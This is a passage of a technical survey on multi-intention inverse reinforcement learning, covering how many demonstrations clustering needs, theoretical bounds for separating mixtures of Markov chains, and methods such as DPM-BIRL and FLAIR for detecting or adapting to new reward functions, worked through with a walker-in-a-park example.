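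Behaviour alone does not determine this split, since adding any function to $R_0$ and subtracting it from every personal part leaves behaviour unchanged. The split therefore depends on the penalty, and it makes sense only if there is a common task. For the careful and hurried walkers, a penalty on squared size would give a shared reward function with 0.7 on dryness and 0.7 on shortness, under which the paths at every fork are equally good. Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that all demonstrators put the task ahead of their personal style.

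They compared the method with adversarial IRL, a neural method that learns a single reward function from all the data. In a pendulum-balancing task with 20 simulated strategies, the method's task reward correlated at 0.998 with the true one, against 0.51 for adversarial IRL. For a hopping robot with two strategies, the figures were 0.943 and 0.89. The personal parts were harder to recover. In the pendulum task, their average correlation with the true preferences was 0.78, against 0.64 for adversarial IRL trained on each strategy separately.

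Ten students then guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After training, the robot hit 83% of the balls and returned 90% with its best stroke. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 for successful returns and 1.28 for the same recordings altered to show a miss. This is encouraging, but there was no true reward function to compare the learned one with.

The method needs a strategy label for every demonstration, so it does not replace clustering. Chen and colleagues suggest first inferring the labels with an existing clustering method. Each cluster would then represent a style, and $R_0$ would represent the aim that several clusters share.

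### Simulated and human demonstrators

The tests with known reward functions used simulated demonstrators, which either optimized those functions or followed policies that the researchers specified. Such demonstrators have no false beliefs, and they have habits or lapses only if someone programs them in. High accuracy on their data shows that an algorithm can tell reward functions apart when little else varies, but it is little evidence of how the algorithm would handle the distracted walker.

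The human recordings have the opposite weakness, because nobody knows what the Singapore taxi drivers or the robot operators wanted at each moment. Researchers can check only how well a model predicts their choices and whether its segments look sensible. A model that represents a difference in skill as a difference in preference can pass both checks, because the weights fitted to the distracted walker predict that walker's choices perfectly.

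Assigning aims to people avoids this problem, because the researcher then knows which aim each person had. The table-tennis study assigned strokes, but those are styles rather than aims, and the algorithm received the labels. In the 2011 highway experiment, one person acted out four driving styles, so skill hardly varied. A stronger test would assign the same few aims to many people of different ability, hide the labels from the algorithm, and check whether the clusters match the aims or the ability.

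## Why clustering needs many demonstrations

Human demonstrations are expensive to collect, so it matters how many of them a clustering method needs. Three premises suggest that it needs a lot:

1. Clusters share no information about rewards, so each cluster needs enough trajectories to solve an IRL problem by itself.
2. A researcher can't ask for more examples of an intention that nobody has labelled, so the rarest intention determines how much data to collect in total.
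3. The algorithm has to infer the labels, which takes enough informative choices in every trajectory.

If one reward function takes 50 trajectories to learn, ten equally common intentions take about 500, and an intention behind 2% of the trajectories takes about 2,500. These totals leave out the extra trajectories needed to infer the labels, which can outnumber all the others when trajectories are short. The figure of 50 also varies widely between problems.

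### What one cluster needs

EM refits each cluster without using the reward weights of the others. Even if nine clusters have large negative weights on collisions, the tenth cluster's weight on collisions depends only on its own trajectories. DPM-BIRL gives every cluster the same reward prior, but the researcher fixes that prior beforehand, so it contains nothing learned from the other clusters. Gleave and Habryka point out that solving each task separately requires a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of tasks.

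Clusters can share information about which features are useful, as they do in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but each cluster still needs its own weights on those features.

The figure of 50 comes from Gleave and Habryka's 9×9 grid, where single-task IRL needed at least that many trajectories. They withheld the features, so the algorithm had to estimate a separate reward for every cell. Most clustering experiments supply features, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate.

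Babeş-Vroman and colleagues measured how a single-expert method, maximum-likelihood IRL, improves with data when it does have features. They used a 16×16 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own unknown reward weight. Moves went in a random direction 30% of the time, and each trajectory had at most 60 steps. From 30 trajectories onwards, the method earned more reward than the six other algorithms tested. Thirty trajectories contain up to 1,800 recorded choices, from which the method had to learn 16 weights. It may have learned enough before or after it overtook the others, and the curves average only five repetitions.

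How much is enough depends on what the reward function is for. In the park, the estimated preference for dry shoes has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}$$

after $m$ choices by walkers with dry rate $p$. For careful walkers, whose dry rate is 0.8 and whose true preference is 1.4, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 320 choices, or 64 walks over five forks. Finding the best policy is much easier, because the estimate only needs the right sign. Three walks give the wrong sign less than once in 200 attempts.

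### Rare intentions

Dividing 50 by an intention's share of the data gives the number of trajectories that will contain 50 examples of it on average, but a particular data set may contain fewer. To be 95% sure of at least 50 examples of an intention with a 2% share, a researcher needs about 3,100 trajectories rather than 2,500. If there are ten equally common intentions, the researcher needs about 700 trajectories rather than 500 to be 95% sure of at least 50 examples of each.

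Whether to collect that much data depends on how much the rare intention matters. Suppose 2% of walkers are hurried and the algorithm treats them all as careful. Each hurried walker loses 7 per walk, but the average loss over all walkers is only 0.14. A city planning its paths might accept that average loss, but someone designing a personal assistant for hurried walkers would not accept a loss of 7. An average EVD weights each intention by how common it is, so it can be small even when the loss for a rare intention is large.

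Both calculations assume that the researcher can recognize the 50 examples in the data. Without labels, the researcher may need far more demonstrations just to notice that a rare intention exists.

### Telling the groups apart

Suppose half of the walkers take the dry branch with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. If each walker passes a single fork, 70% of the choices are dry on average. A population in which everyone takes the dry branch with probability 0.7 produces the same distribution of choices, so we could not detect the two groups even with a million walkers.

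With two forks per walker, the groups leave a trace. Someone who took the dry branch at one fork probably belongs to the group with the higher rate, and is therefore more likely to take it at the other. If a group with share $\rho$ has dry rate $p_A$, everyone else has dry rate $p_B$, and the overall dry rate is $\bar p$, the correlation between the two choices is

$$r = \frac{\rho(1-\rho)(p_A-p_B)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

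Here the true correlation $r$ is $0.04/0.21$, or 0.19. If there were only one group, a correlation measured on $n$ walkers would vary around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. The true correlation equals two standard errors when $n = 4/r^2$, which is about 110 walkers. Even with that many walkers, the measured correlation would be less than two standard errors in about half of all samples.

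| Population | Correlation | Walkers needed with two forks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at 0.9, 50% at 0.5 | 0.19 | 110 |
| 50% at 0.8, 50% at 0.6 | 0.048 | 1,760 |
| 2% at 0.9, 98% at 0.5 | 0.013 | 25,000 |

Halving the gap between the groups while keeping the average at 0.7 divides the correlation by 4 and multiplies the number of walkers needed by 16. A rare group is similarly hard to detect. If one group has a 2% share, it takes about 25,000 walkers to notice that there are two groups, ten times the 2,500 from the simple calculation. At a 1% share it takes about 100,000, because halving a small share also halves the correlation.

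Two forks show that the walkers differ, but not how. If 80% of walkers have a dry rate of 0.8 and 20% have a dry rate of 0.3, then 53% of walks have two dry branches, 34% have one and 13% have none. The equal mix of 0.9 and 0.5 gives the same percentages. A third fork separates the two populations only slightly, with all three choices dry on 42.7% of walks in the equal mix and 41.5% in the 80/20 mix. Telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 300 walkers, even if they are the only two possibilities.

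Rabani, Schulman and Swamy (2012) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* that recovering a mixture of $K$ groups, without assumptions about the groups, requires some people to supply at least $2K-1$ observations each. With at most $2K-2$ observations per person, two very different populations can produce exactly the same data. They also proved that when each person supplies only a fixed multiple of $K$ observations, the number of people needed can grow exponentially with $K$. Both limits apply even to choices with two outcomes, such as a fork. But only a small part of the sample has to supply $2K-1$ observations, since their algorithm uses just one or two from each of the other people.

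The forks in the park are all alike, but a driver makes many different decisions. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) gives a similar rule for different choices. Observing $2K-1$ independent choices is enough if, at each one, every group has its own probability of each option. A choice at which two groups behave alike does not count towards this total.

*The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) gives an algorithm for people who each make $2K$ two-way choices. The number of people it needs is

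$$\left(\frac{1}{w_{\min}}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\zeta}\right)^{O(K)}$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share and $\zeta$ is the smallest difference between two groups' choice probabilities. The squared share matches the calculation in the park, where halving a rare group's share quadrupled the number of walkers. The second factor is why many similar intentions are so costly, since every additional intention raises the power of $1/\zeta$.

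### How long one trajectory should be

Even if the two groups' dry rates are known exactly, a single walk may be too short to show which group the walker belongs to. Call the walkers with a dry rate of 0.9 type A and those with a dry rate of 0.5 type B, and start from even odds. Each dry branch multiplies the odds for type A by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each wet branch divides them by $0.5/0.1 = 5$. For a type A walker, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

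$$0.9 \ln 1.8 - 0.1 \ln 5 \approx 0.37$$

per fork. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of 2.94, so an average type A walker gets there after about 8 forks. For type B the logarithm moves by 0.51 per fork in the other direction, and the same odds take about 6 forks.

Many walkers need more forks than the average. After 8 forks, the odds for a type A walker are at least 19 to 1 only if the walker took the dry branch every time, which happens on 43% of walks. One wet branch leaves the odds at 12 to 1. If the gap between the two types' dry rates is half as wide, with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the averages rise to about 32 and 28 forks.

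Only choices that differ between intentions count towards these numbers. For example, the exit a driver takes can be more informative about their intention than an hour of driving on the motorway.

### Guarantees for mixtures of Markov chains

If a person follows a fixed policy in a fixed environment, the states they visit form a Markov chain. People with different policies usually produce different chains, so theorems about separating mixed Markov chains apply to demonstrations, even though they don't involve rewards.

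Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*, showed that trajectories of only three states can be enough to recover a mixture. Their algorithm recovers $L$ chains on $n$ states from the probabilities of every three-state sequence. It requires $n \ge 2L$, a positive probability that each chain starts in each state, and a condition on the transition probabilities that almost all mixtures satisfy. *Markovletics* (2024) adds that with trajectories this short, the chains have to differ in every state. Many demonstrations don't meet this requirement, because people with different aims often behave alike in most states.

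The result also assumes that the researcher knows the three-state probabilities exactly. Estimating all of them to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n^3 \log n/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, so short trajectories are enough in principle, but only if there are very many of them. For a grid with 64 cells, $n^3$ is about 262,000. Gupta and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated mixtures of three six-state chains, which have over 100 unknown parameters, and compared it with EM on samples of up to a billion sequences. It was more accurate than EM and more than ten times as fast.

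Longer trajectories change the balance. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, proved that their algorithm labels every trajectory correctly, with high probability, if the number of trajectories $N$ and their length $H$ are at least of the order of

$$N \sim \frac{K^2 S}{f_{\min}^2\,\alpha^3\Delta^8}, \qquad H \sim \frac{K^{3/2}\,t_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha^3\Delta^6}$$

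ignoring logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states and $f_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. The theorem assumes that $K$ is known and that any two groups differ by at least $\Delta$ in the transition probabilities of some state that both groups visit at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

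For each frequently visited state, the algorithm estimates where each trajectory tends to go next, and it links two trajectories if their estimates are close. Estimates from a single short trajectory are noisy, so the algorithm first uses the whole data set to find the few directions in which the groups differ and discards variation in all other directions. This lets additional trajectories make up for the shortness of each one.

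These bounds grow faster than the total from the simple argument. Going from two equally common intentions to ten multiplies $K^2/f_{\min}^2$ by 625, but multiplies the simple argument's total by only 5. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the number of trajectories in the bounds by 256, compared with 16 in the park example. But the bounds give a number that is sufficient for this algorithm, and fewer trajectories may be enough. Kausik and colleagues describe the dependence on $f_{\min}$, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ as conservative.

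The theorem's version for Markov chains applies to IRL, because a transition from one state to the next includes the person's choice. The version for decision processes requires the groups to differ in how the environment responds to an action. Demonstrators in one park all face the same environment and differ only in their choices, so $\Delta$ would be zero under that version.

Kausik and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an 8×8 grid with a mixing time of about 25 steps. Clustering improved sharply once the trajectories had between 60 and 70 steps, a little under three mixing times. Even with 1,000 trajectories, EM did much worse from random starting points than from the method's clusters. The full method, which starts EM from those clusters, labelled 96.6% of the trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starts and 50%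 for guessing.

Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, supplied a lower bound, which limits what any reasonable algorithm can do. It depends on how far apart the two most similar groups are, measured by

$$D = \min_{k \ne k'} \sum_s P_k(s)\, \text{KL}\big(p_k(\cdot \mid s),\, p_{k'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

plus a small term for differences in starting states. $P_k(s)$ is the fraction of time that group $k$ spends in state $s$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average gain in log-odds from observing one transition, which is the 0.37 per fork calculated for type A walkers. A state adds little to $D$ if the groups seldom visit it or behave alike there.

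The share of wrongly labelled trajectories cannot fall faster than about $e^{-2HD}$ as trajectories get longer. This bound applies to algorithms that still work when the group sizes change slightly, which excludes an algorithm with the right answer built in. Labelling every trajectory correctly requires $HD$ to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trajectories. This requirement is mild, because going from a thousand trajectories to a million only doubles the required length.

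Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It groups the trajectories by their transition frequencies, estimates one chain per group, and then moves each trajectory to the chain that makes it most probable. For the guarantee to hold, either $K$ or a measure of how quickly the chains mix must be known, and the groups must visit broadly the same states. When all states are about equally common, trajectory length must also grow with $S^2$, whereas the bounds of Kausik and colleagues require a length of order $S^3$ and a number of trajectories of order $S^4$.

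For a grid of 64 cells, $S^2$ is 4,096, yet clustering experiments in IRL have succeeded on such grids with 40 steps per trajectory. I think this is mainly because the theorems treat every transition probability as unknown, whereas an IRL algorithm is usually given the environment's dynamics and has to estimate only a handful of reward weights. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much data IRL needs, and more useful for showing what makes a problem harder, such as similar policies, rare groups and trajectories that end before people do anything distinctive.

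How the amount of data needed grows with the number of intentions, $K$, depends on the length of the trajectories. *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2010) proved that for mixtures of normal distributions, the amount of data must in general grow exponentially with the number of components. For any fixed number of components, the requirement is polynomial if their shares and the distances between them stay away from zero. Short trajectories resemble these mixtures because the data show the groups only as a blend. When each trajectory is long enough to label by itself, the dependence on $K$ becomes polynomial, as in the bounds of Kausik and colleagues.

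### One comparison per person

Preference comparisons can leave very little data per person. Developers of language models often show people two responses to a prompt and record which one they prefer. A person who makes one comparison is like a walker who passes one fork. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient when people belong to unobserved groups, and that feedback with three options would help. A ranking of three responses contains more than one comparison by the same person. Another solution is to record who made each comparison. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses an EM algorithm, adapted from Chakraborty and colleagues, that assigns each user to the cluster that best explains all of that user's comparisons. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) fits a mixture of models directly to comparisons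 and infers a hidden type for each comparison from the prompt and the two responses. Its training provably converges, but only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. The merged solution in the park is also a stationary point, so the guarantee does not show that the method finds the real groups.

### When clustering saves data

Whether clustering needs many demonstrations depends on the method it is compared with. It often needs less data than fitting a reward function to each unlabelled trajectory separately.

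Choi and Kim tested this in an 8×8 grid with 16 regions, each with its own reward weight. For each of ten problems, they drew three random reward functions with mostly zero weights, and they varied the number of 40-step trajectories per reward function from 2 to 12. With the fewest trajectories, EM and DPM-BIRL grouped them poorly and had about the same EVD as separate Bayesian fits. As the number increased, both methods did better than the separate fits, and DPM-BIRL did significantly better than EM.

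At the top of that range, a correct cluster holds 12 trajectories, or 480 choices. That is far fewer than 50 trajectories, probably because there were only 16 weights to find and most were zero. In the highway simulator, which had six features, three trajectories per driver were enough for DPM-BIRL to beat separate fitting.

The comparison favours clustering in one respect, because each separate fit used only one trajectory and so could not improve as the researchers added more. A fit to all of one agent's trajectories would have improved, but it requires knowing which agent produced each trajectory. The curves therefore show that grouping is worthwhile when there are no labels, but not how much better the results would be with them.

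Snoswell and colleagues included a method that was given the true labels, and in ElementWorld clustering from a good starting point did about as well. The labels were easy to infer there because each intention preferred a different element and an agent crossing the lanes showed its preference many times. Twelve trajectories were enough in the 2011 puddle grid, which was small and had only three basic features. Small data sets can be enough when the reward functions are simple and the behaviour is distinctive.

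Longer trajectories can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. A walker who passes five forks provides ten pairs of choices instead of one, so detecting the equal mix of 0.9 and 0.5 takes about 11 walkers instead of about 110. The total number of choices also falls, from 220 to 55. For the group with a 2% share, the number of walkers falls from 25,000 to about 2,500.

Longer trajectories help only if each one follows a single intention throughout, and they can't make up for an intention that is missing from the sample. An intention behind 2% of demonstrations has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 trajectories, and it takes about 150 to bring that chance below 5%.

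### Errors that more data leaves in place

Collecting more walks makes each cluster's weights more precise, and it also reduces one of EM's problems. In the earlier example with three walks, both clusters drifted towards the same dry rate. Near that merged solution, each round of EM multiplies a small difference between the two dry rates by approximately

$$\frac{\text{observed variance of the dry counts}}{\text{variance expected from one dry rate}}$$

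The three walks varied less than walks with a single dry rate do on average, so the difference shrank. With many five-fork walks from an equal mix of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio of actual variance to the variance expected from a single rate is about 1.8, so small differences grow. More data from two real groups therefore makes the merged solution unstable. The 73.2% accuracy of randomly started EM on 1,000 trajectories suggests that other poor solutions can survive in richer environments.

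Collecting more walks doesn't make the label of any particular walk certain. Even if the researcher knows both dry rates exactly and assigns each walk to the more probable group, 13% of the assignments are wrong with five forks per walk, 6% with ten, and 1.6% with twenty, however many walkers there are.

Such mistakes can also distort the reward functions. If the researcher estimates each group's dry rate from the five-fork walks assigned to it, the results are 0.91 and 0.44 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, however many walks there are. Type B walkers, who are indifferent between the branches, then appear to prefer the short one. This bias arises because the sorting moves type B walkers who happened to take many dry branches into the other group. EM with responsibilities avoids the bias by dividing uncertain walks between the clusters, if the walks are long enough to identify the groups and EM finds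 the best solution.

Reward ambiguity remains even when every label is right and every dry rate is exact. Weights of 1.4 on dryness and 0 on shortness still produce the same walks as weights of 2.4 and 1. Another thousand walks through this park would not distinguish the two, but adding a fork between a short wet branch and a long wet one would. Walkers with weights of 1.4 and 0 would take the short branch half the time, while those with weights of 2.4 and 1 would take it 73% of the time.

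## What happens when a new reward function appears

Suppose an algorithm has finished clustering and a new person demonstrates the task once. If this person shares an intention with people in the data, the algorithm only has to recognise it. If the intention is new, the algorithm has to detect that none of its reward functions fits and then learn another from very little data. A method can be good at recognising known intentions but have no way of detecting or learning new ones, and the early tests measured little besides recognition.

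### Averaging the known reward functions

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues treat the clusters from EM as a fixed list of possible reward functions. They use Bayes' rule, as in the E step, to compute the probability $p_k$ that a new trajectory came from cluster $k$. The learner now needs a single policy, although it is unsure which reward function is right. Let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The value of the policy under reward function $r_k$ is the sum of $f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Its average value over the possible reward functions is

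$$\sum_k p_k \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a) \Big(\sum_k p_k\,r_k(s,a)\Big)$$

The frequencies $f_\pi$ don't depend on which reward function is right, so we can swap the order of the sums. The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the optimal policy for the averaged reward function in the brackets.

Averaging rewards across clusters can lead to behaviour that no single cluster would produce. Suppose a safe route, a fast route and a middle route have rewards of 10, 0 and 6 for a cautious driver, and 0, 10 and 6 for a hurried one. If the driver is equally likely to be either, the average rewards are 5, 5 and 6, so the learner takes the middle route, which is a sensible compromise if the driver must be one of these two.

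Each weight in the averaged reward function falls between the smallest and largest values of that weight among the known clusters, because the probabilities $p_k$ are never negative and add up to 1. If every cluster has a negative weight on collisions, the average does too, even for a new driver who hits other cars on purpose.

In the park with four forks, intention A has a dry rate of 0.9 and intention B has a dry rate of 0.5. A new walker seeks out puddles and takes the wet path at all four forks. This walk has likelihood 0.0001 under A and 0.0625 under B, so with equal shares Bayes' rule assigns it to B with probability 0.998. A's preference for dry shoes is 2.20 and B's is 0, so the average weighted by these probabilities is about 0.0035. Because this average is positive, the policy that is optimal for it takes the dry path every time. If the walker's true dry rate is 0.1, this policy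 loses 2.2 at each fork, or 8.8 per walk.

More wet paths only raise B's probability. After a hundred of them, that probability is practically 1 and the averaged preference is practically 0, but the preference can never become negative.

The method can miss a new intention even when it lies between the known ones. A walker with a dry rate of 0.7 has a preference of 0.85, which an average of A and B could match. But after 70 dry and 30 wet choices, the odds favour B by about 1,260 to 1, and the averaged preference is again close to 0. This happens because the weights measure how likely each cluster is to be the right one, not which combination of clusters fits best.

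Babeş-Vroman and colleagues state that the rule assumes the new trajectory comes from the same population as the old ones. This assumption may fail in one of their motivating examples, surveillance that classifies people as normal or threatening from their inferred intentions. A threatening intention may well be missing from the recordings, and the rule would then assign the trajectory to the known intention that fits best, however poorly. Their highway test could not reveal this problem because the new trajectory came from Student, one of the four driving styles in the training data.

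### Leaving room for a new reward function

It would be wrong to conclude that clustering cannot adapt at all. Choi and Kim drop the same-population assumption by using the Dirichlet process rule for opening clusters. After $M$ trajectories, with $n_k$ of them in cluster $k$, the prior for the reward function behind a new trajectory is

$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+M}\,P_0(r) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\alpha+M}\,\delta(r-r_k)$$

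Here $P_0$ is the fixed prior over reward functions, and $\delta(r-r_k)$ puts all its probability on the known reward function $r_k$. DPM-BIRL multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the new trajectory, averages over its sampled clusterings, and uses the mean of the result as its estimate.

That calculation requires an integral over all possible new reward functions. To avoid it, Choi and Kim replace $P_0$ with a single point $\hat r$, the reward function with the highest posterior probability given the new trajectory alone. Suppose the park has 5 trajectories in cluster A and 7 in cluster B, $\alpha$ is 1, and the fitted reward function gives the puddle-seeker a wet rate of 0.9.

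| Candidate | Prior weight | Likelihood of four wet paths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| B | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| New, fitted point | 1 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| New, averaged over a uniform prior | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |

The fitted point gives a probability of $0.6561/(0.0005+0.4375+0.6561)$, or 0.60, that the reward function is new. The exact calculation, with a prior that makes every dry rate equally likely, gives 0.31.

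The gap arises mostly because the point approximation uses the walk twice, first to choose the new reward function and then to score it. A and B did not have this advantage because their reward functions were fixed before the walk began. The exact calculation also counts new reward functions that would have explained the walk badly, such as a strong preference for dry shoes. The choice of prior explains a smaller part of the gap. A normal prior on the preference, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, produces the fitted wet rate of 0.9, and averaging over that prior gives 0.36.

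In this example the approximation does no harm. The estimated preference for dry shoes is −1.32 with the fitted point and −0.65 with the uniform prior, so both versions correctly recommend the wet path. With more features, the bias towards inferring a new reward function can become large. The fitted point raises the likelihood by a factor of 3.3 for one preference, and the factor would be about 1,250 for six independent preferences with four such choices each. A familiar driver could then be mistaken for a new one because a reward function fitted to the driver's latest choices explains them better than one learned earlier. The estimate would still be usable, but it would benefit less from the earlier data.

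### What the old clusters contribute

Earlier data affect this calculation only through the known reward functions, which compete with the new one as explanations, and the sizes of their clusters. The data don't affect $\hat r$ itself, because clusters share no information about rewards. For example, if a new driver's recording contains no other cars, a standard normal prior gives the new reward function a weight of 0 on collisions, even if every known driver avoids them.

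In a Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed $P_0$, each cluster's reward function is drawn independently from $P_0$, so earlier reward functions give no information about a new one. This follows from the model, not the shortcut, and would change only if the prior were learned from the clusters.

The transfer rule also handles each new trajectory separately. If a second puddle-seeker takes four wet paths, the rule again gives a probability of 0.31 for a new reward function. Analysing the two walks together would raise it to 0.44 for each, because a single new cluster could explain both. A single longer walk with eight wet paths in a row would raise it further, to 0.80.

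### Familiar drivers in the tests

Choi and Kim tested the rule in their highway simulator. After learning from three trajectories for each of three drivers, every method had to infer the reward function behind new trajectories.

| Method | EVD for the new trajectories |
|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian fit | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, $K=3$ | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, $K=6$ | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
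| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

The new trajectories were 20 recordings of a driver chosen at random from the same three, so the test measured how well each method recognised a driver it had already seen. DPM-BIRL reduced EVD by about a quarter compared with a fit to the new trajectory alone, because it could use what it had already learned about that driver. EM with three clusters did badly, as it had in training, because it had often merged drivers with different aims, and matching a driver to a mixed cluster doesn't help estimate that driver's reward function.

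For an unfamiliar driver, DPM-BIRL would have to rely on $\hat r$, which is much the same as a separate fit. The saving of a quarter would probably disappear, and if DPM-BIRL mistook the driver for a familiar one, the result could be worse than a separate fit. Choi and Kim report that DPM-BIRL clearly beat EM on new trajectories in the 8×8 grid, but they don't say whether the reward functions behind those trajectories had occurred in the training data.

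### Noticing that nothing fits

Bayes' rule only compares the known intentions with each other, and dividing by the total hides how badly all of them fit. One remedy is to check the total itself. With equal shares of A and B, about 3.1% of ordinary four-fork walks consist entirely of wet paths. If 2% of walkers were puddle-seekers with a wet rate of 0.9, and a learner flagged every all-wet walk as new, only 30% of the flagged walks would come from puddle-seekers. With eight forks, the figure would be 82%. Detecting a new intention reliably therefore takes longer trajectories or several from the same person.

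*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) uses the reliability parameter $\beta$ to detect demonstrations that none of the robot's known objectives explains. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one infers it together with the reward weights. It holds the overall size of the weights constant because doubling them has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If a known objective explains the demonstration, a high $\beta$ fits best. If the best-fitting $\beta$ is low for every objective, the person's behaviour looks random under all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

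They illustrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table gave high probability to the right weights and the highest available $\beta$. A real person's demonstration of the same aim gave the right weights with a somewhat lower $\beta$. The researchers then simulated someone who wanted to keep the cup away from a person's body, which none of the features measures. The probability spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$.

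In this last case, a researcher must add a feature for keeping the cup away from someone's body before any cluster can represent that wish. The puddle-seeker needs only a new cluster with a new weight on dryness, which the features already measure. Without the added feature, DPM-BIRL would try to explain the cup demonstration with new weights on the old features, so a new cluster's reward function may still be poor.

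A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous, because it can come from a clumsy demonstrator with a familiar aim. Bobu and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which the robot explains a new aim fairly well with its existing features and treats the rest as noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of possible objectives becomes richer, and think only much more human input can resolve it. In the park, cluster B already has this effect. It describes someone with no preference, who takes every sequence of paths with equal probability, so it fits any walk exactly as well as chance does.

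### Combining old strategies

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, designed a method for demonstrations that arrive one after another. They object that earlier clustering methods need all the data at the start, which is unrealistic for a robot that people keep teaching after delivery. Their method, FLAIR, maintains a growing set of strategies, each with its own policy and reward function. For each new demonstration, it takes these steps:

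1. Combine the existing policies. At each moment the robot performs a weighted average of the actions they recommend, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. FLAIR tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one whose behaviour comes closest to the demonstration.
2. If the combination is close enough, accept it and add no strategy. FLAIR measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states that the demonstrator and the robot visit.
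3. Otherwise, train a new policy and reward function on the demonstration with adversarial IRL. If the new policy comes closer than the combination did, keep it as a new strategy.
4. Update the reward functions, including a task reward that all the strategies share.

Like the 2011 average, FLAIR's combinations are limited to the range between known strategies. But FLAIR chooses the weights to fit the demonstrations, so it could match a walker with a dry rate of 0.7 by mixing A and B equally. When no combination fits, FLAIR creates a new strategy, as it would for the puddle-seeker.

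Averaging actions makes more sense for a robot arm than for a fork in a path, but it can still fail with an arm. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average hits the obstacle. In step 2, FLAIR guards against this by running the combined policy and comparing the result with the demonstration.

Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR on three simulated control tasks. The baselines were adversarial IRL and the 2020 method that splits each reward function into a shared task and a personal style. The returns below come from runs with ten demonstrations.

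| Task | Strategies after 10 demonstrations | Strategies after 100 | FLAIR's return | Best baseline's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 6.3 | 17 | −38.5 | −166.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 5.3 | 10 | −6,346.6 | −7,418.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 3.3 | 6 | −7,064.0 | −30,637.2 |

The paper reports that FLAIR's returns were 57% higher on average. All the returns are negative, so FLAIR's were that much closer to zero. Its policies matched each demonstrator's style only slightly better, with an average divergence 4% below that of adversarial IRL. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from doing the task better rather than from imitating the individual more closely.

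Finding a good combination took 78% fewer episodes (runs in the simulator) than training a new policy to the same standard. This understates the saving, because the comparison excludes policies that had not reached that standard after 10,000 episodes: three of adversarial IRL's ten and four of the 2020 method's. The figure doesn't measure any change in the number of demonstrations people have to give.

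For the runs with 100 demonstrations, the researchers created five basic policies and 95 random mixtures of them. This suits FLAIR well, because it searches for such mixtures. Five strategies would have been enough, but FLAIR kept 17 in the pendulum task. That is still far fewer than one per demonstration, and performance was as good as or better than with ten demonstrations.

The pendulum task also directly measures how well FLAIR detects that a demonstration needs a new strategy. Given one such demonstration and one that a mixture can explain, the closeness score ranks them correctly 92% of the time. The right threshold depends on whether the user prefers better imitation or fewer strategies to train.

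Chen and colleagues also tried the combinations on a real table-tennis robot. One person taught it four strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob), and 28 participants then each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. The participants watched the robot perform three policies in random order and rated each policy on how well it did the task and how well it matched their preference.

| Policy | Task score | Preference score |
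|---|---|---|
| Best combination of the four strokes | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Policy learned from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Worst combination | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best combination beat learning from scratch even on preference, where a policy trained for one person might be expected to do better. This may be because most participants' strokes lay within the range of the four known ones, or because there were too few demonstrations to train a good policy from scratch. Either would be a reason to reuse old strategies. The study didn't test whether FLAIR would detect a stroke outside that range.

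### Order and forgetting

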